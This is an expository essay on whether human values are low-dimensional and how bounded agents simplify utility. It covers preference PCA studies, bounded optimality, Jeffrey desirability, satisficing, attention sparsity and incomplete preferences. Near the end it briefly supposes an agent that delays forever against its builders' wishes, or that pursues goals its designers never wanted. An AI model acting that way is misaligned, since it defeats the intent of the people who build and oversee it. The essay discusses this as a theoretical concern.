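The post suggests measuring the dimension of human values by asking people to make many value-related comparisons and testing how well the answers so far predict the next ones. If k dimensions determine the answers, predictions should improve quickly and then level off at an "elbow", somewhere between the order of k log k and k² comparisons. For k = 10, the post's estimate is about 150 comparisons. This is more than both k log k (about 23, using natural logarithms) and k² (100), so the estimate depends on an unstated constant, and an experimenter could not work out k from the position of the elbow alone.

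How much data a predictor needs about a person depends on what it has already learned from other people. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) tested a reward model, which predicts the responses a person will prefer, trained on one user's answers alone. The model needed more than 500 comparisons to reach full performance. Higashi's model, in *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026), could predict some of a new person's judgements of faces, artworks and photographs from only 10 to 20 of them. It had already learned from other people how the items differ, and it described each new person with just four numbers. Those numbers place a person relative to other people and do not describe the values that people share.

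Even with this head start, Higashi's predictions sometimes kept improving with more ratings. For artworks, accounting for individual differences raised the correlation between predicted and actual ratings by 0.092 after 20 ratings and by 0.123 after 100.

### Principal components of human preferences

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a method for finding a few directions that account for most of the variation in a dataset. The first component is the direction along which the data vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to those before it. No other set of the same number of directions explains more variance, so *From Weights to Words* (2026) uses PCA as a benchmark for preference dimensions with readable names.

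The post cites *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that a few dimensions capture most preferences. The researchers used 550,000 pairs of responses to prompts. In each pair, either a person or a GPT model had marked one response as preferred. A language model turned each response into an embedding, a long list of numbers representing its content, and the researchers applied PCA to the differences between the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses.

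The first principal component alone predicted preferences about as well as an ordinary reward model, and most of the best-performing components were among the first 40 of 2,048. Combining components and adjusting their weights to each type of task raised accuracy on one benchmark from 0.733 to 0.814, with gains levelling off at about 100 components. But random directions reached about 0.787 with the same adjustment, so roughly two-thirds of the gain did not depend on PCA. Luo and colleagues don't report the share of variance that these components explain. That share would measure how responses vary in the model's embeddings, which may differ from how much people care about each difference.

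Studies that apply PCA directly to people's answers find that a handful of components leaves much of the variance unexplained. *Who Owns That?* (2026), which covers judgements about ownership, reports that 18 components explain 80 per cent of the variance in 108 sets of human responses, compared with 14 for language models' answers. In *QoNext* (2025), the first two components explain slightly more than 40 per cent of the variance in users' ratings of their experience with AI models. One commenter under the bottleneck post had guessed that fewer than ten components would explain most of the variance in how people rank actions. The 18 components for ownership alone exceed that guess, although some of the variance may be noise, which no small set of components can capture.

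Other research looks at how much people's preferences differ. *LoRe* (2025) describes a common approach that assumes a few shared components can reproduce everyone's preferences, so a model's use of few components is not evidence that people's preferences have only a few. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested whether accounting for individual differences improves predictions. They fitted one direction for the whole population and a separate adjustment for each user, using data from 1,029 users in one dataset and 200 in another. The individual adjustments gave no reliable improvement in either dataset. The method detected an artificial preference signal that the researchers added to the first dataset, raising accuracy from 0.54 to 0.83, but they could not rule out weaker or more complex differences between users.

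Of these results, this one most strongly supports a low-dimensional view, but the shared direction predicted only about 67 per cent of choices correctly in the second dataset. The direction is also a list of 4,096 weights on features computed by a model with eight billion parameters, so it can depend on many aspects of the world.

The answer also varies with what people are judging. Higashi analysed ten datasets with about 20,000 raters and found that people judging faces mostly differed in how much weight they gave to shared dimensions. For artworks, 28 per cent of raters in one sample leaned the opposite way from the population on the abstract-to-figurative dimension, though far fewer did in another sample judging the same works.

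### Why ordinary cases may not settle extreme ones

Variance explained depends on which cases the researchers sampled as well as on what people care about. For an additive utility function whose features vary independently, feature i accounts for this share of the variance:

wᵢ²σᵢ² / Σ wⱼ²σⱼ²,

where wᵢ is the weight on the feature and σᵢ² is its variance in the sample. A feature that hardly varies contributes almost nothing, however much it matters.

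Suppose the planner gives a park 3 points, a school 5 and clean water 100. Half the towns in her sample have a park, half have a school, and all but one in a million have clean water. The park and the school together explain about 99.9 per cent of the variance in her utility. An analyst could leave out clean water and still predict nearly all her judgements, but would badly misjudge a town without it. Consciousness could be similar in Yudkowsky's example, because every ordinary human life has a conscious subject and so it would explain none of the variance in a survey of such lives.

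The preference data show signs of this. Luo and colleagues found that preferences in ordinary chat relied mainly on the first few components, while those about safety drew much more evenly on the first hundred. *Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025), the other study that the bottleneck post cites, used 80 pairs of responses to compare a small language model with a version tuned to follow instructions. Chaudhury copied internal activity from the tuned model into the original. Four components, with about 15 per cent of the variance, reproduced nearly the whole shift towards preferred responses. However, a table in the paper lists a "variance ratio" of 0.986 for this test, which is hard to reconcile with 15 per cent. If the lower figure is right, most of the variance had little to do with the preferences that the tuning instilled.

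Yudkowsky expects the same problem when an AI learns values from examples. Factual reasoning has a simple core, such as preferring simpler hypotheses that fit the evidence, so a system that masters some factual problems may do well on very different ones. If values have no such core, an AI that judges many familiar cases correctly may still misjudge a case unlike any of them.

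## Having a utility function without being able to compute it

Even if human values have no short description, an agent might still act well according to them. The argument from size depends on the assumption that an agent must be able to evaluate its utility function, at least roughly, before the function can guide its behaviour. This assumption fails if a designer, or a process such as evolution, has already done the evaluating. It may also fail for an agent that judges its own options, if the agent can judge events without first judging complete outcomes.

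### Utility as a yardstick for programs

Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* describes an agent as a rule that takes everything the agent has perceived so far and gives its next action. A utility function U assigns a number to each complete history of the environment. The paper places this function outside the agent, as part of the definition of the designer's problem. Some agents may contain an explicit representation of U, but this is "by no means required".

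Suppose a program l runs on a machine M in an environment E and produces the history h(l, M, E). If the designer is unsure which environment the agent will face, the program's value is the average utility of the histories it would produce:

V(l, M) = Σ p(E) × U(h(l, M, E)), summed over all environments E.

A bounded-optimal program is one with the highest value among those the machine can run:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M), over all programs l that M can run.

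A perfectly rational agent must follow the best of all possible rules for acting, even if no program on its machine could carry out that rule in time. Russell and Subramanian call a rule computable if some program eventually gives the right action, and feasible if a program gives it when the agent needs it. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would choose the right move, but it might take 10^50 times too long and would lose on time. A computer with eight megabytes of program memory can hold any one of 2^67,108,864 programs. At least one of them has the best expected score against a given group of grandmasters under tournament rules, so a bounded-optimal program exists, although nobody knows which one it is.

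The town planner's table gives a smaller example. Suppose she wants a program to choose plans for many towns, each of which lacks the land or money for some amenities. The rule "build everything available, but leave out the night bus if the town can have both a park and a school" picks the best available plan in all eight cases. A program that follows this rule is bounded-optimal on any machine that can run it, but it contains no utilities, and nobody could work out her table from it.

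If all forty amenities are always available, the program only has to store the best plan, which takes forty bits, while the table has more than a trillion entries. But if any combination of amenities can be missing, there are more than a trillion possible situations, and the program's rule could be about as long as the table unless the best choices follow some pattern. How much storage a program saves by leaving out the utility function therefore depends on how many situations it has to handle and how regular the best responses are.

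Russell and Subramanian prove their main results for agents like an automatic mail sorter. The sorter reads each address with neural networks and must send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. A correctly sorted letter is worth 1, a missorted letter is worth 0, and a rejected letter has a fixed value. Slower networks are more accurate. The program runs a fixed sequence of networks, and when the next letter arrives, the sorter acts on its best answer so far.

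If the designer knows when the next letter will come, the best program runs only one network, the most accurate that finishes in time. If arrival times vary, a quick network followed by a slower one can do better, because the sorter still has an answer if the next letter interrupts the slower network. When letters arrived at six a minute in a simulation with forty networks, the best sequence did about 7 per cent better than the best single network on the same hardware. Some optimal sequence always runs from the least to the most accurate network, so the sorter can use its latest answer without ever calculating a utility.

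An agent can sometimes do well even when its designer does not know the whole utility function. Russell and Subramanian construct a program for cases where the designer does not know how the value of an answer will depend on when it arrives. It runs the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on. To match a program designed for a five-second deadline, it has to finish the runs for one, two, four and eight seconds. These take fifteen seconds, or less than four on a machine four times as fast. The same program therefore works for a family of utility functions, provided that they all rank the actions in the same order and that the program receives a signal when it must stop.

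These results move the work of evaluation from the agent to the designer, or to whatever process compares programs by their outcomes. Russell and Subramanian show that the sorter's designer can rely on estimates. If each trained network is within ε of the best possible network of its speed, and each estimate of a network's quality is within e of the truth, then with high probability the finished program falls short of the best one by at most ε + 2e. But the designer gets these estimates from training episodes in which the utility of each outcome is known. If utility depended on thousands of features that nobody measures, the designer might be no better than the agent at evaluating outcomes. Russell and Subramanian also expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve with richer kinds of program.

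### Reductive utility

An agent that meets options its designer did not foresee needs some way to judge them. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argues that it does not need a function that scores whole worlds. He opposes a view he calls reductive utility, which holds that the agent's beliefs are about possible worlds, each a complete physical configuration of the universe; that its preferences are a function from these worlds to numbers; and that some program can compute this function.

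The first two tenets already make the function large. If a world is an arrangement of particles and the agent cares about beauty and consciousness, the function must contain a detector for each that takes the particles as input. The two tenets also rule out purely moral uncertainty, because an agent that knew every physical fact would have all the information it needed to determine the world's utility.

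The third tenet can seem to follow because the agent has to use the function. If it chooses by searching for worlds with high utility, it has to be able to calculate their utilities. It is also unclear what it would mean for an agent that is itself a computer program to have preferences that no program can compute.

Demski says he has heard this view in conversation but has not seen anyone set it out and defend it in writing. In a later comment, he adds that he made it more extreme than it needed to be so that he could make several points at once. Someone can reject one of its tenets and keep the others. The planner's table, for instance, is an ordinary computable utility function, but its outcomes are combinations of amenities rather than arrangements of particles.

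### A utility function that no program computes

To make the third tenet precise, we can write each world as an infinite string of bits. A utility function is computable if some program, given any world and any margin of error ε, prints a number within ε of that world's utility and halts. The program reads only finitely many bits before it halts. It prints the same number for every world that starts with those bits, so the utilities of any two of these worlds differ by at most 2ε. Computability therefore implies a kind of continuity, in which details far enough along the string make little difference. This kind of continuity is separate from the continuity axiom for lotteries.

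Computability also limits the dimension of the function. For any margin of error, there is a number N such that the program never reads past the first N bits of any world. If there were no such N, some world would keep the program reading forever. For example, if a good day t is worth 1/2^t and a bad day is worth nothing, the first ten days determine the total utility to within 0.001. A computable utility function over infinitely many yes-or-no features can therefore be approximated, to within any margin, by one that depends on finitely many of them, although N may be far too large for any real machine.

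Demski gives a simple utility function that breaks this rule. Pressing a button is worth 10 to an agent, whichever day it does so, and never pressing it is worth −10. The agent loses nothing by waiting one more day, but waiting forever is the worst outcome.

Suppose a program could compute this function to within 1. Given the world in which the agent never presses the button, the program would have to print a number within 1 of −10 after reading finitely many days, say a thousand. It would print the same number for a world that is identical for those thousand days but in which the agent first presses the button on day 1,001. The utility of that world is 10, so no program can compute the function to within 1.

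An advocate of reductive utility could welcome this result, because it excludes a troublesome kind of preference. If pressing the button on day k were worth 11 − 1/k and never pressing it were still worth −10, each day would be a better day to press than the one before, so the agent would have no best plan. A reviewer, in a review printed under Demski's essay, doubts that agents need uncomputable utility functions and recommends understanding the computable ones first. But some familiar hopes, such as the hope that humanity never dies out, have the same form as the button example, because no finite stretch of history can establish that they have been fulfilled.

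An agent may be unable to use even a computable utility function. If each observation can be any whole number, such a function may have no upper limit. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), de Blanc considers an agent that has a utility function without an upper limit and gives some probability to every computable environment. He proves that every policy then has infinite or undefined expected utility, provided that the probabilities do not shrink faster than every computable rate. Short programs can produce enormous numbers, and in some environments these numbers determine the agent's utility. These utilities grow faster than the environments' probabilities shrink, so the expected utility sum has infinitely many terms of at least 1. De Blanc notes that the simplest remedy is a bounded utility function.

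The button's utility function is bounded and easy to maximise. A one-line program that presses the button on the first day gets 10, the most any agent can get. This program is bounded-optimal by Russell and Subramanian's definition, even though no program can compute the utility function.

### Attaching utility to events

Demski's alternative comes from Richard Jeffrey, whose decision theory the mathematician Ethan Bolker later put into axioms. As Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains, the theory assigns both probabilities and utilities to propositions, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends". The utility of a proposition, which Jeffrey called its desirability, measures how good it would be to learn that the proposition is true. If A and B cannot both be true, then

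U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The swimmer in Broome's example might get cramp. Suppose the chance of cramp is 2 per cent, swimming with cramp has a utility of −40, and swimming without it has a utility of 10 (these numbers are invented). The utility of the swim is then the weighted average 0.02 × (−40) + 0.98 × 10 = 9. The figure of −40 is an average too, since a swimmer with cramp might drown. Under Bolker's axioms, every event splits into more specific events, so no event is a complete world with a utility of its own.

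An agent can use this rule to evaluate an event without listing the worlds in which it happens. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives another reason to prefer Jeffrey's theory to Leonard Savage's, which requires an agent to rank every possible assignment of consequences to states of the world, including assignments she thinks impossible. With the planner's eight plans as consequences and just ten states, she would have to rank 8^10 assignments, or about a billion. In Jeffrey's theory, she considers only events that she thinks could happen.

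This does not automatically reduce the number of values. Three yes-or-no features give eight plans but 255 possible events, since any non-empty set of plans is an event. The agent saves memory only if she needs values for just a few of these events. Suppose the planner has to decide on a night bus before anyone has settled the park or the school, and she thinks each of the four combinations of park and school is equally likely. By her table, the bus has a desirability of (7 + 6 + 4 + 1)/4 = 4.5, and no bus has a desirability of (9 + 5 + 3 + 0)/4 = 4.25. She needs only these two numbers to choose the bus.

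But the numbers depend on her beliefs as well as her values. If she comes to think that the park and the school each have a 90 per cent chance, independently of each other, the bus has a desirability of 6.58 and no bus 8.01. She should now decide against the bus, even though her table is the same. If she had stored only 4.5 and 4.25, she could not have calculated the new numbers. She would have needed either the utilities of more specific events or some other way to revise her estimates.

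Preferences alone may not separate an agent's beliefs from her values. Suppose an agent gives probability 1/2 to an event with utility 1, and probability 1/2 to its opposite, which has utility −1. Broome sets out a theorem of Bolker's which implies that her preferences also fit probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 with utilities of 2/3 and −2. This holds if every more specific event has a utility above −2 on the original scale. Under the theorem, preferences determine the probabilities uniquely only when utility has neither an upper nor a lower limit.

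### Updating in the button example

Jeffrey's rule lets an agent evaluate its options in the button example even though no program computes the utility of every world. Suppose the agent initially gives probability 1/2 to never pressing the button, 1/4 to pressing it on the first day, 1/8 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on (again, the numbers are invented). Its expected utility is 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × (−10) = 0.

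If the first day passes without a press, the agent rules out that possibility and rescales the remaining probabilities. Before rescaling, a press on a later day has probability 1/4 and never pressing has 1/2, so the chance that the agent will ever press the button is now 1/3. After n days without a press, the chance is 1/(1 + 2^n), and expected utility is 20 times this chance, minus 10.

| Days without a press | Chance of ever pressing | Expected utility |
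|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.33 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.78 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | −9.98 |

Each line takes only a little arithmetic, and the agent never has to inspect an infinite world. On the first morning, "I press today" has a desirability of 10 and "I don't press today" has a desirability of −3.33, so, as Demski notes, such an agent presses the button immediately.

The calculation requires the agent to have probabilities for its own acts. This agent assigns a probability of only 1/4 to pressing on the first day, yet it presses as soon as it compares its options. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that such probabilities make no sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Joyce and Rabinowicz replied that the probabilities are meaningful and that deliberation often requires them.

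A better-known objection is that desirability confuses evidence with causes. In an example Broome discusses, you and your twin must each act nicely or nastily without knowing what the other will do. You get 5 if both of you are nice and 1 if both are nasty. If only one of you is nasty, that one gets 7 and the other gets nothing. You expect your twin to act as you do. If you are 90 per cent sure of this, acting nicely has a desirability of 4.5 and acting nastily 1.6. But your choice has no effect on hers, and whatever she does, you get more by being nasty. Broome concludes that this may be a good objection to using desirability to make decisions, but not to using it to measure how good an event would be. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* answers the objection differently, by combining Jeffrey's framework with a decision rule that tracks causes.

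### What the agent still has to work out

The review under Demski's essay accepts that an agent should not have to define its values in terms of fundamental physics, since it would then have to redefine them whenever its theory of physics changed. But the reviewer thinks Jeffrey's framework provides only a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions, explain how observations change their desirability, and include a useful proof about agents that work this way. The reviewer adds that the problem does not require giving up utility functions, and cites infra-Bayesian physicalism, which keeps them but replaces ordinary averages with another kind of expectation.

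The second objection is that events can be as hard to evaluate as worlds. Suppose coin tosses select a random computer program, and a machine presses the button on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. Anyone can compute the chance of a press on a given day by running the possible programs for that many steps. But the chance that the machine will ever press the button is the chance that a random program halts, which is Chaitin's constant. No program can compute this number to arbitrary accuracy. If we call it c, the expected utility is 20c − 10, which is also uncomputable.

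An agent that could press the button itself would still know what to do, because no alternative is worth more than 10. But it would need to know more about c to choose between leaving the button to the machine and taking a sure payoff of, say, 3. It could find higher and higher lower bounds on c by running programs for longer, but it would have no general method for working out how close they were to c. The earlier calculation worked because the agent started with simple beliefs about when it would press the button.

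Demski hopes to handle such cases with logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. The agent may revise its expectations in any way, as long as no one can exploit them too easily through a series of bets. It treats utility as an uncertain quantity that it keeps estimating, and has no utility function.

These estimates may be wrong, because logical induction does not guarantee that an agent's beliefs will converge on the truth about questions that no program can settle, such as whether the agent will ever stop procrastinating. If waiting brings some benefit, as in the variant where each day is better than the last, the agent could put off pressing the button for ever while still believing that it will eventually do so. Demski regards this belief as coherent but fallible, and says that the builders of such a system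 might object strongly to what it did. The reviewer is not convinced that logical induction solves the problem.

Even when expectations are computable, they may take too long to compute. Demski acknowledges that a complicated prior can make expectations extremely hard to calculate, and that keeping them coherent can be very difficult. For a bounded agent, these difficulties may matter more than the uncomputable cases, which involve infinite histories that no real agent will ever store.

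An ordinary utility function can shift the difficulty to the agent's beliefs in the same way. In the button example, we could define two outcomes, "the agent presses the button at some time" and "the agent never presses it", with utilities of 10 and −10. The utility function is then a table with two entries, and the only difficulty is estimating the probability of each outcome. Jeffrey's framework makes this shift natural, but other frameworks also allow it.

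Whether the move helps depends on how manageable the agent's beliefs are. Without any known structure, a probability distribution over n yes-or-no features needs 2^n − 1 numbers, so an agent that cannot store a table of utilities cannot store one of probabilities either. It might still estimate the desirability of some events directly from experience. A planner who has seen how towns fare with and without night buses can estimate the value of a night bus without scoring every possible town. But if most of those towns had no park or school, her estimate will mislead her in a town that has both.

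## How bounded agents simplify what they value

An agent that can't work out everything it cares about still has to choose. It can stop at the first option that is good enough, ignore whatever is unlikely to change its choice, leave some options uncompared, or learn to score options from examples. Each method also determines what happens to the features the agent hasn't weighed, often without the agent noticing.

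### Satisficing

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon replaces the utility function with a much coarser one. An outcome is worth 1 if it is satisfactory and 0 if it isn't, and the boundary between the two is the agent's aspiration level. A person selling a house might count any price above $15,000 as satisfactory. The agent looks for an act whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory and takes the first one it finds.

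This function treats $16,000 and $25,000 alike, although any seller would prefer the larger sum. Simon replies that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. A function with a single step may also be a fair approximation when extra money adds less and less to utility. Simplifying in this way can greatly reduce computation. Simon tried a similar method on two chess positions, looking for moves that led to clearly won positions. He estimated that it cut about 10^24 possible lines of play to fewer than 100.

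A threshold on overall utility would still require the agent to evaluate whole outcomes. Simon avoids this by giving each outcome a list of scores, one for each thing the agent values, such as the salary, climate and prestige of a job. Each score Vᵢ has its own aspiration level kᵢ, and an outcome is satisfactory if

Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every i.

The agent never has to decide how much prestige would make up for a bad climate.

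Suppose the town planner insists on a park and a school but has no target for the night bus. Two of her eight plans qualify: one with only the park and school, worth 9, and one with all three amenities, worth 7. She takes whichever she sees first, so she is acting as if the night bus made no difference to a plan's value.

How long an agent has to search depends on how many features she insists on, not on how many there are. If developers send her plans with random combinations of forty amenities and she insists on two, she will have to look at four plans on average. Insisting on ten takes about a thousand plans, and insisting on all forty takes about a trillion.

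Simon expects aspiration levels to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and to fall when they are scarce. A more persistent agent widens its search before it lowers its standards. He also works out the house seller's best aspiration level, her lowest acceptable price each day. It equals the price she can expect to get if she doesn't sell that day and sets her later prices optimally. To calculate this, she needs almost complete information about future offers. Without it, she can start high and adjust her price as offers come in.

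### Several goals with no common scale

The economist Reinhard Selten built a fuller theory on these ideas, called aspiration adaptation theory, and first published it with Heinz Sauermann in 1962. As Selten explains in *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements* (2011), an agent in this theory has several goals and no utility function that combines them. Each goal has a scale of possible targets. An order of urgency determines which target the agent tries to raise first, and the agent can find out whether a given set of targets is feasible.

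Suppose the planner has £13 million and two goals, school places and parkland. Every 500 school places cost £3 million and every 5 hectares of park cost £2 million. She starts with 500 places and 5 hectares, and school places are the more urgent goal.

| School places | Hectares of park | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | £5m | Feasible, so raise school places |
| 1,000 | 5 | £8m | Feasible, so raise school places |
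| 1,500 | 5 | £11m | Feasible, so raise school places |
| 2,000 | 5 | £14m | Too expensive, so raise parkland instead |
| 1,500 | 10 | £13m | Feasible |

She can't afford to raise either target again, so she stops and carries out the last plan. If parkland had been more urgent, she would have ended with 500 places and 25 hectares, also for £13 million. She never compares these two results, as a planner with a utility function would.

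If her starting targets are too expensive, she lowers one of them a step at a time until the plan is feasible, then tries to raise her targets again. Amenities outside her list of goals don't affect these steps, so she treats them as worthless unless she changes the list.

Selten argues for doing without utility on the grounds that checking a body of preference or probability judgements for consistency is NP-complete. But a computer can quickly check some kinds of consistency, such as whether a list of statements of the form "A is better than B" is free of cycles. An agent with only a few judgements may also have no trouble, as with the insurance company's contracts.

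The theory has some experimental support. In *Dealing with Dynamic Decision Problems when Knowledge of the Environment Is Limited*, Selten, Pittnauer and Hohnisch asked people to run a simulated monopoly for fifty periods. Participants knew which variables affected which, but not by how much. They chose their own short-term goals and set a target for each, and the computer told them whether the targets were feasible. In 92 per cent of periods, they finished with more than one goal. The theory predicts that people with several goals will change exactly one target at a time, raising it when possible and lowering it when necessary. The paper reports that participants usually did this. But the software required them to set targets, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have done so unprompted.

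Participants whose goals more often covered profit, product quality and brand awareness tended to earn more. The most successful participant covered all three in every period and earned over 94 per cent of the highest possible profit. Someone who neglects quality can make a high profit for a while but earns less later. The correlation may partly exist because participants who understood the market better both chose better goals and earned more.

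In *Modeling Agents through Bounded Rationality Theories* (2009), Rosenfeld and Kraus looked for similar habits without asking anyone for targets. They had computer science students write programs for two tasks, each with a known best strategy. The students had two weeks to write a draft, then a week to improve it after seeing how it compared with the others. Their grades depended on how well their programs did.

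In the first task, students wrote 41 programs to shop for a television. Prices averaged 1,000, with a standard deviation of 200, and each store visit cost 15. The best strategy is to buy at the first price below 789, however many stores the program has visited. This strategy costs 789 on average, including the visits. Fourteen students were told to do as well as possible, and their programs paid an average of 828. The other 27 had to imitate their own shopping habits, and their programs paid an average of 835, which was not significantly worse.

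Three judges classified the strategies. By their average count, about 30 of the 41 programs bought a television immediately if the price was low enough, and otherwise bought the cheapest one they had found after a fixed number of stores. Rosenfeld and Kraus interpret this as lowering an aspiration level. Another five programs visited a fixed number of stores and then bought the cheapest television. Most of the students therefore simplified the problem by using the number of stores visited, which the best strategy ignores.

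In the second, harder task, a different group of students wrote 57 programs to set a monopolist's price and quality over fifty periods, without knowing two of the constants that determined profit. The average profit was 41,878, about a third below the best possible 61,598, and no program used the optimal method. The judges classed about 44 of the programs as using elements of aspiration adaptation, mostly because they dealt with price before quality. But about half of these searched for only one of the two values and set the other by a fixed rule, which Rosenfeld and Kraus call a trivial case. If these are not counted, the share falls from 77 to 39 per cent. Two of the judges counted 18 non-trivial cases, and the third counted 30.

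The study is evidence that people search one variable at a time and settle for a good enough result. It doesn't show that they have goals they cannot compare, because both tasks had a single measure of success that the students knew.

### Attending to a few features

An agent can also keep its utility function and simplify its picture of the situation. Gabaix's *A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality* (2014) considers an agent whose best action depends on thousands of variables. Each variable xᵢ measures a deviation from a default value, which is typically an average. The agent gives each variable an attention weight mᵢ between 0 and 1, then acts as if its value were mᵢxᵢ. If the weight is 0, the agent assumes the default.

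In the version that Gabaix recommends for most uses, and with uncorrelated variables, the agent chooses its weights to minimise

½ Σ Lᵢ(1 − mᵢ)² + κ Σ mᵢ.

The first sum approximates the utility the agent loses through inattention, and the second is the cost of paying attention. Lᵢ is the product of three numbers: the variance of the variable, the square of how far a unit change in it should move the action, and how steeply losses grow as the action departs from the best one. The solution is

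mᵢ = 1 − κ/Lᵢ if Lᵢ is greater than κ, and mᵢ = 0 otherwise.

The agent then takes the action that is best in its simplified picture. It completely ignores any variable that hardly varies or would hardly change its action.

Suppose the planner sets budgets for many towns, with κ and the steepness of losses both equal to 1 (the numbers are invented). Typical variation in the number of children should move a budget by 5 units, so Lᵢ is 25 and her attention is 0.96. Typical variation in fuel prices should move it by 2, so her attention is 0.75. Typical variation in rainfall should move it by only 0.5, so she ignores rainfall. A contaminated water supply would call for another 100 units, but it affects only one town in a million. The standard deviation of contamination is therefore about 0.001, which should move a budget by about 0.1. Lᵢ is about 0.01, so she ignores contamination and assumes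 that every town has clean water, even though she values it.

Some evidence suggests that buyers give only partial attention to taxes and fuel prices. On a scale where 1 is full attention, Gabaix cites an estimate that shoppers respond to taxes as if their attention were 0.35, and another that car buyers respond to fuel prices as if theirs were 0.72. A third study, also of car buyers, could not rule out full attention.

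An agent may also ignore a combination of features while attending to each of them in some other way. In an example from Kőszegi and Matějka (2020), in *Choice Simplification*, a consumer buys quantities y₁ and y₂ of two goods that each cost 1. She wants to maximise the expected value of

(t + x₁)y₁ + (t + x₂)y₂ − y₁²/2 − y₂²/2 − θy₁y₂ − (y₁ + y₂).

Here t is her average taste for the goods, and x₁ and x₂ are independent changes in her taste for each, with mean 0 and equal variance. θ lies between −1 and 1. It is positive if the goods are substitutes, so that having one makes the other less useful, and negative if they are complements. Before buying, she has time to learn only one of x₁, x₂, their sum or their difference.

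If the goods are substitutes, she does best to learn the difference between x₁ and x₂, because it tells her how to divide her money. She learns nothing about their sum, so her total spending stays at 2(t − 1)/(1 + θ). With t = 4 and θ = 1/2, she always spends 4. She buys 2 of each good if she likes them equally, but 3 of the first and 1 of the second if x₁ exceeds x₂ by 1. If the goods are complements, she does best to learn the sum. She then varies her total spending but always buys equal amounts of the two goods.

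A busy planner would therefore fix a leisure budget and think only about how to divide it between a swimming pool and a gym. For buses and bus shelters, which are more useful together, she would fix the proportions and think about how much to spend in total. If both the pool and the gym became more popular, her leisure budget would stay the same, even though she would raise it if she considered everything.

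In Kőszegi and Matějka's general model, an agent maximises expected utility minus a cost of information. It ignores any combination of tastes whose importance, multiplied by the variance of the agent's initial uncertainty about it, falls below a threshold proportional to that cost. As the cost rises, the agent fixes budgets for narrower categories. Keeping money for different purposes in separate envelopes fits this model, but people also use budgets to control themselves. A more telling test would be of Kőszegi and Matějka's new prediction that people put the goods that most easily replace one another into the same budget.

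In both models, the agent must already know roughly how much everything matters in order to decide what to ignore. Gabaix suggests that a fast, largely unconscious process makes the selection. Kőszegi and Matějka suggest that people find good simplifications by trial and error and turn them into habits. Habits can work well for weekly shopping but are less help to a planner designing a kind of town nobody has built before.

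### Leaving comparisons open

An agent has incomplete preferences if, for some pair of outcomes, it neither prefers one nor finds them equally good. Suppose the planner has no preference between town A, which has a larger park, and town B, which has a better school. To test whether she finds them equally good, we can add a bench to A's park, which she considers a small improvement. If she found the towns equally good before, she should now prefer A. If she still prefers neither, her preferences are incomplete. Philosophers call this the small-improvement test.

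The test is not conclusive. The bench may be too small a change for her to notice, or she may have a preference she hasn't yet worked out. The second possibility matters especially for a bounded agent, since an unfinished calculation can look just like a gap in its values.

Gaps in an agent's ranking of outcomes become more common as features are added. Suppose the agent prefers one outcome to another only if the first is better on every feature, and that features vary continuously and independently. With n features, the chance that it can rank two random outcomes is 2^(1 − n). This is 1 in 4 with three features, 1 in 512 with ten and about 1 in 550 billion with forty.

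Simple ways of filling the gaps can produce contradictions. Suppose the planner prefers whichever of two plans is better on most features. From best to worst, her three plans rank A, B, C for schools; B, C, A for parks; and C, A, B for buses. A beats B on schools and buses, B beats C on schools and parks, and C beats A on parks and buses, so she has no best plan. Doyle notes that results similar to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which is about combining different people's rankings, limit any method that assembles preferences piece by piece. He expects every automatic way of handling the resulting inconsistencies to fail in some situations.

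An agent may still do well to leave most comparisons open, because making them takes time. Doyle describes problem-solving methods that work with highly incomplete preferences, but warns that too many gaps can prevent effective action. One remedy is to estimate how much filling each gap would improve the decision, and to fill the gaps with the largest expected gains. Suppose the planner thinks plan A is equally likely to be 10 points better or 10 points worse than plan B. A study that settled the question would raise her expected utility by 5 points, so it is worth doing if the time it takes is worth 1 point to her. If the difference were only 1 point either way, the same study would raise her expected utility by only 0.5 points, and she should leave the comparison open.

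To use this remedy, she must guess the size of a difference before weighing it, on the same scale as the cost of studying it. Simon doubts that agents generally have this information. In his view, they know neither the cost of finding more options nor how to weigh their goals against one another.

Gaps in an agent's preferences can also lead it into bad trades. A planner who has town A with the bench might swap it for B, and later swap B for A without the bench. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she ends up with something worse than she started with. She can prevent this by refusing anything worse than an option she has already given up, as long as she remembers what she gave up.

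### Learning an evaluator from examples

Someone who cannot write down a utility function may still be able to score particular cases. The planner could score a thousand existing towns and train a program to predict her scores for new ones. The earlier argument against built-in utility oracles implies that any agent that has complex goals and chooses by scoring imagined futures will need a learned evaluator like this program.

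The argument uses the example of an agent with a seemingly simple goal, maximising the number of paperclips in the far future. Its designers must choose what its built-in utility function takes as input. If the input is what the agent observes, the designers have to know in advance what a universe full of paperclips would look like through its sensors. The agent would also lose utility whenever it looked away from its paperclips, and the function could stop working if someone replaced a camera. If the input is the agent's internal model of the world, the function can include paperclips the agent cannot currently see. But that model changes as the agent learns, so the designers would have to understand concepts the agent has not yet formed. The problem does not arise in chess, because the rules define both the possible positions and what counts as winning.

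This shows that the function would be hard to write, but not that writing it is impossible. An agent with a badly written function could still make coherent choices in pursuit of something its designers never wanted.

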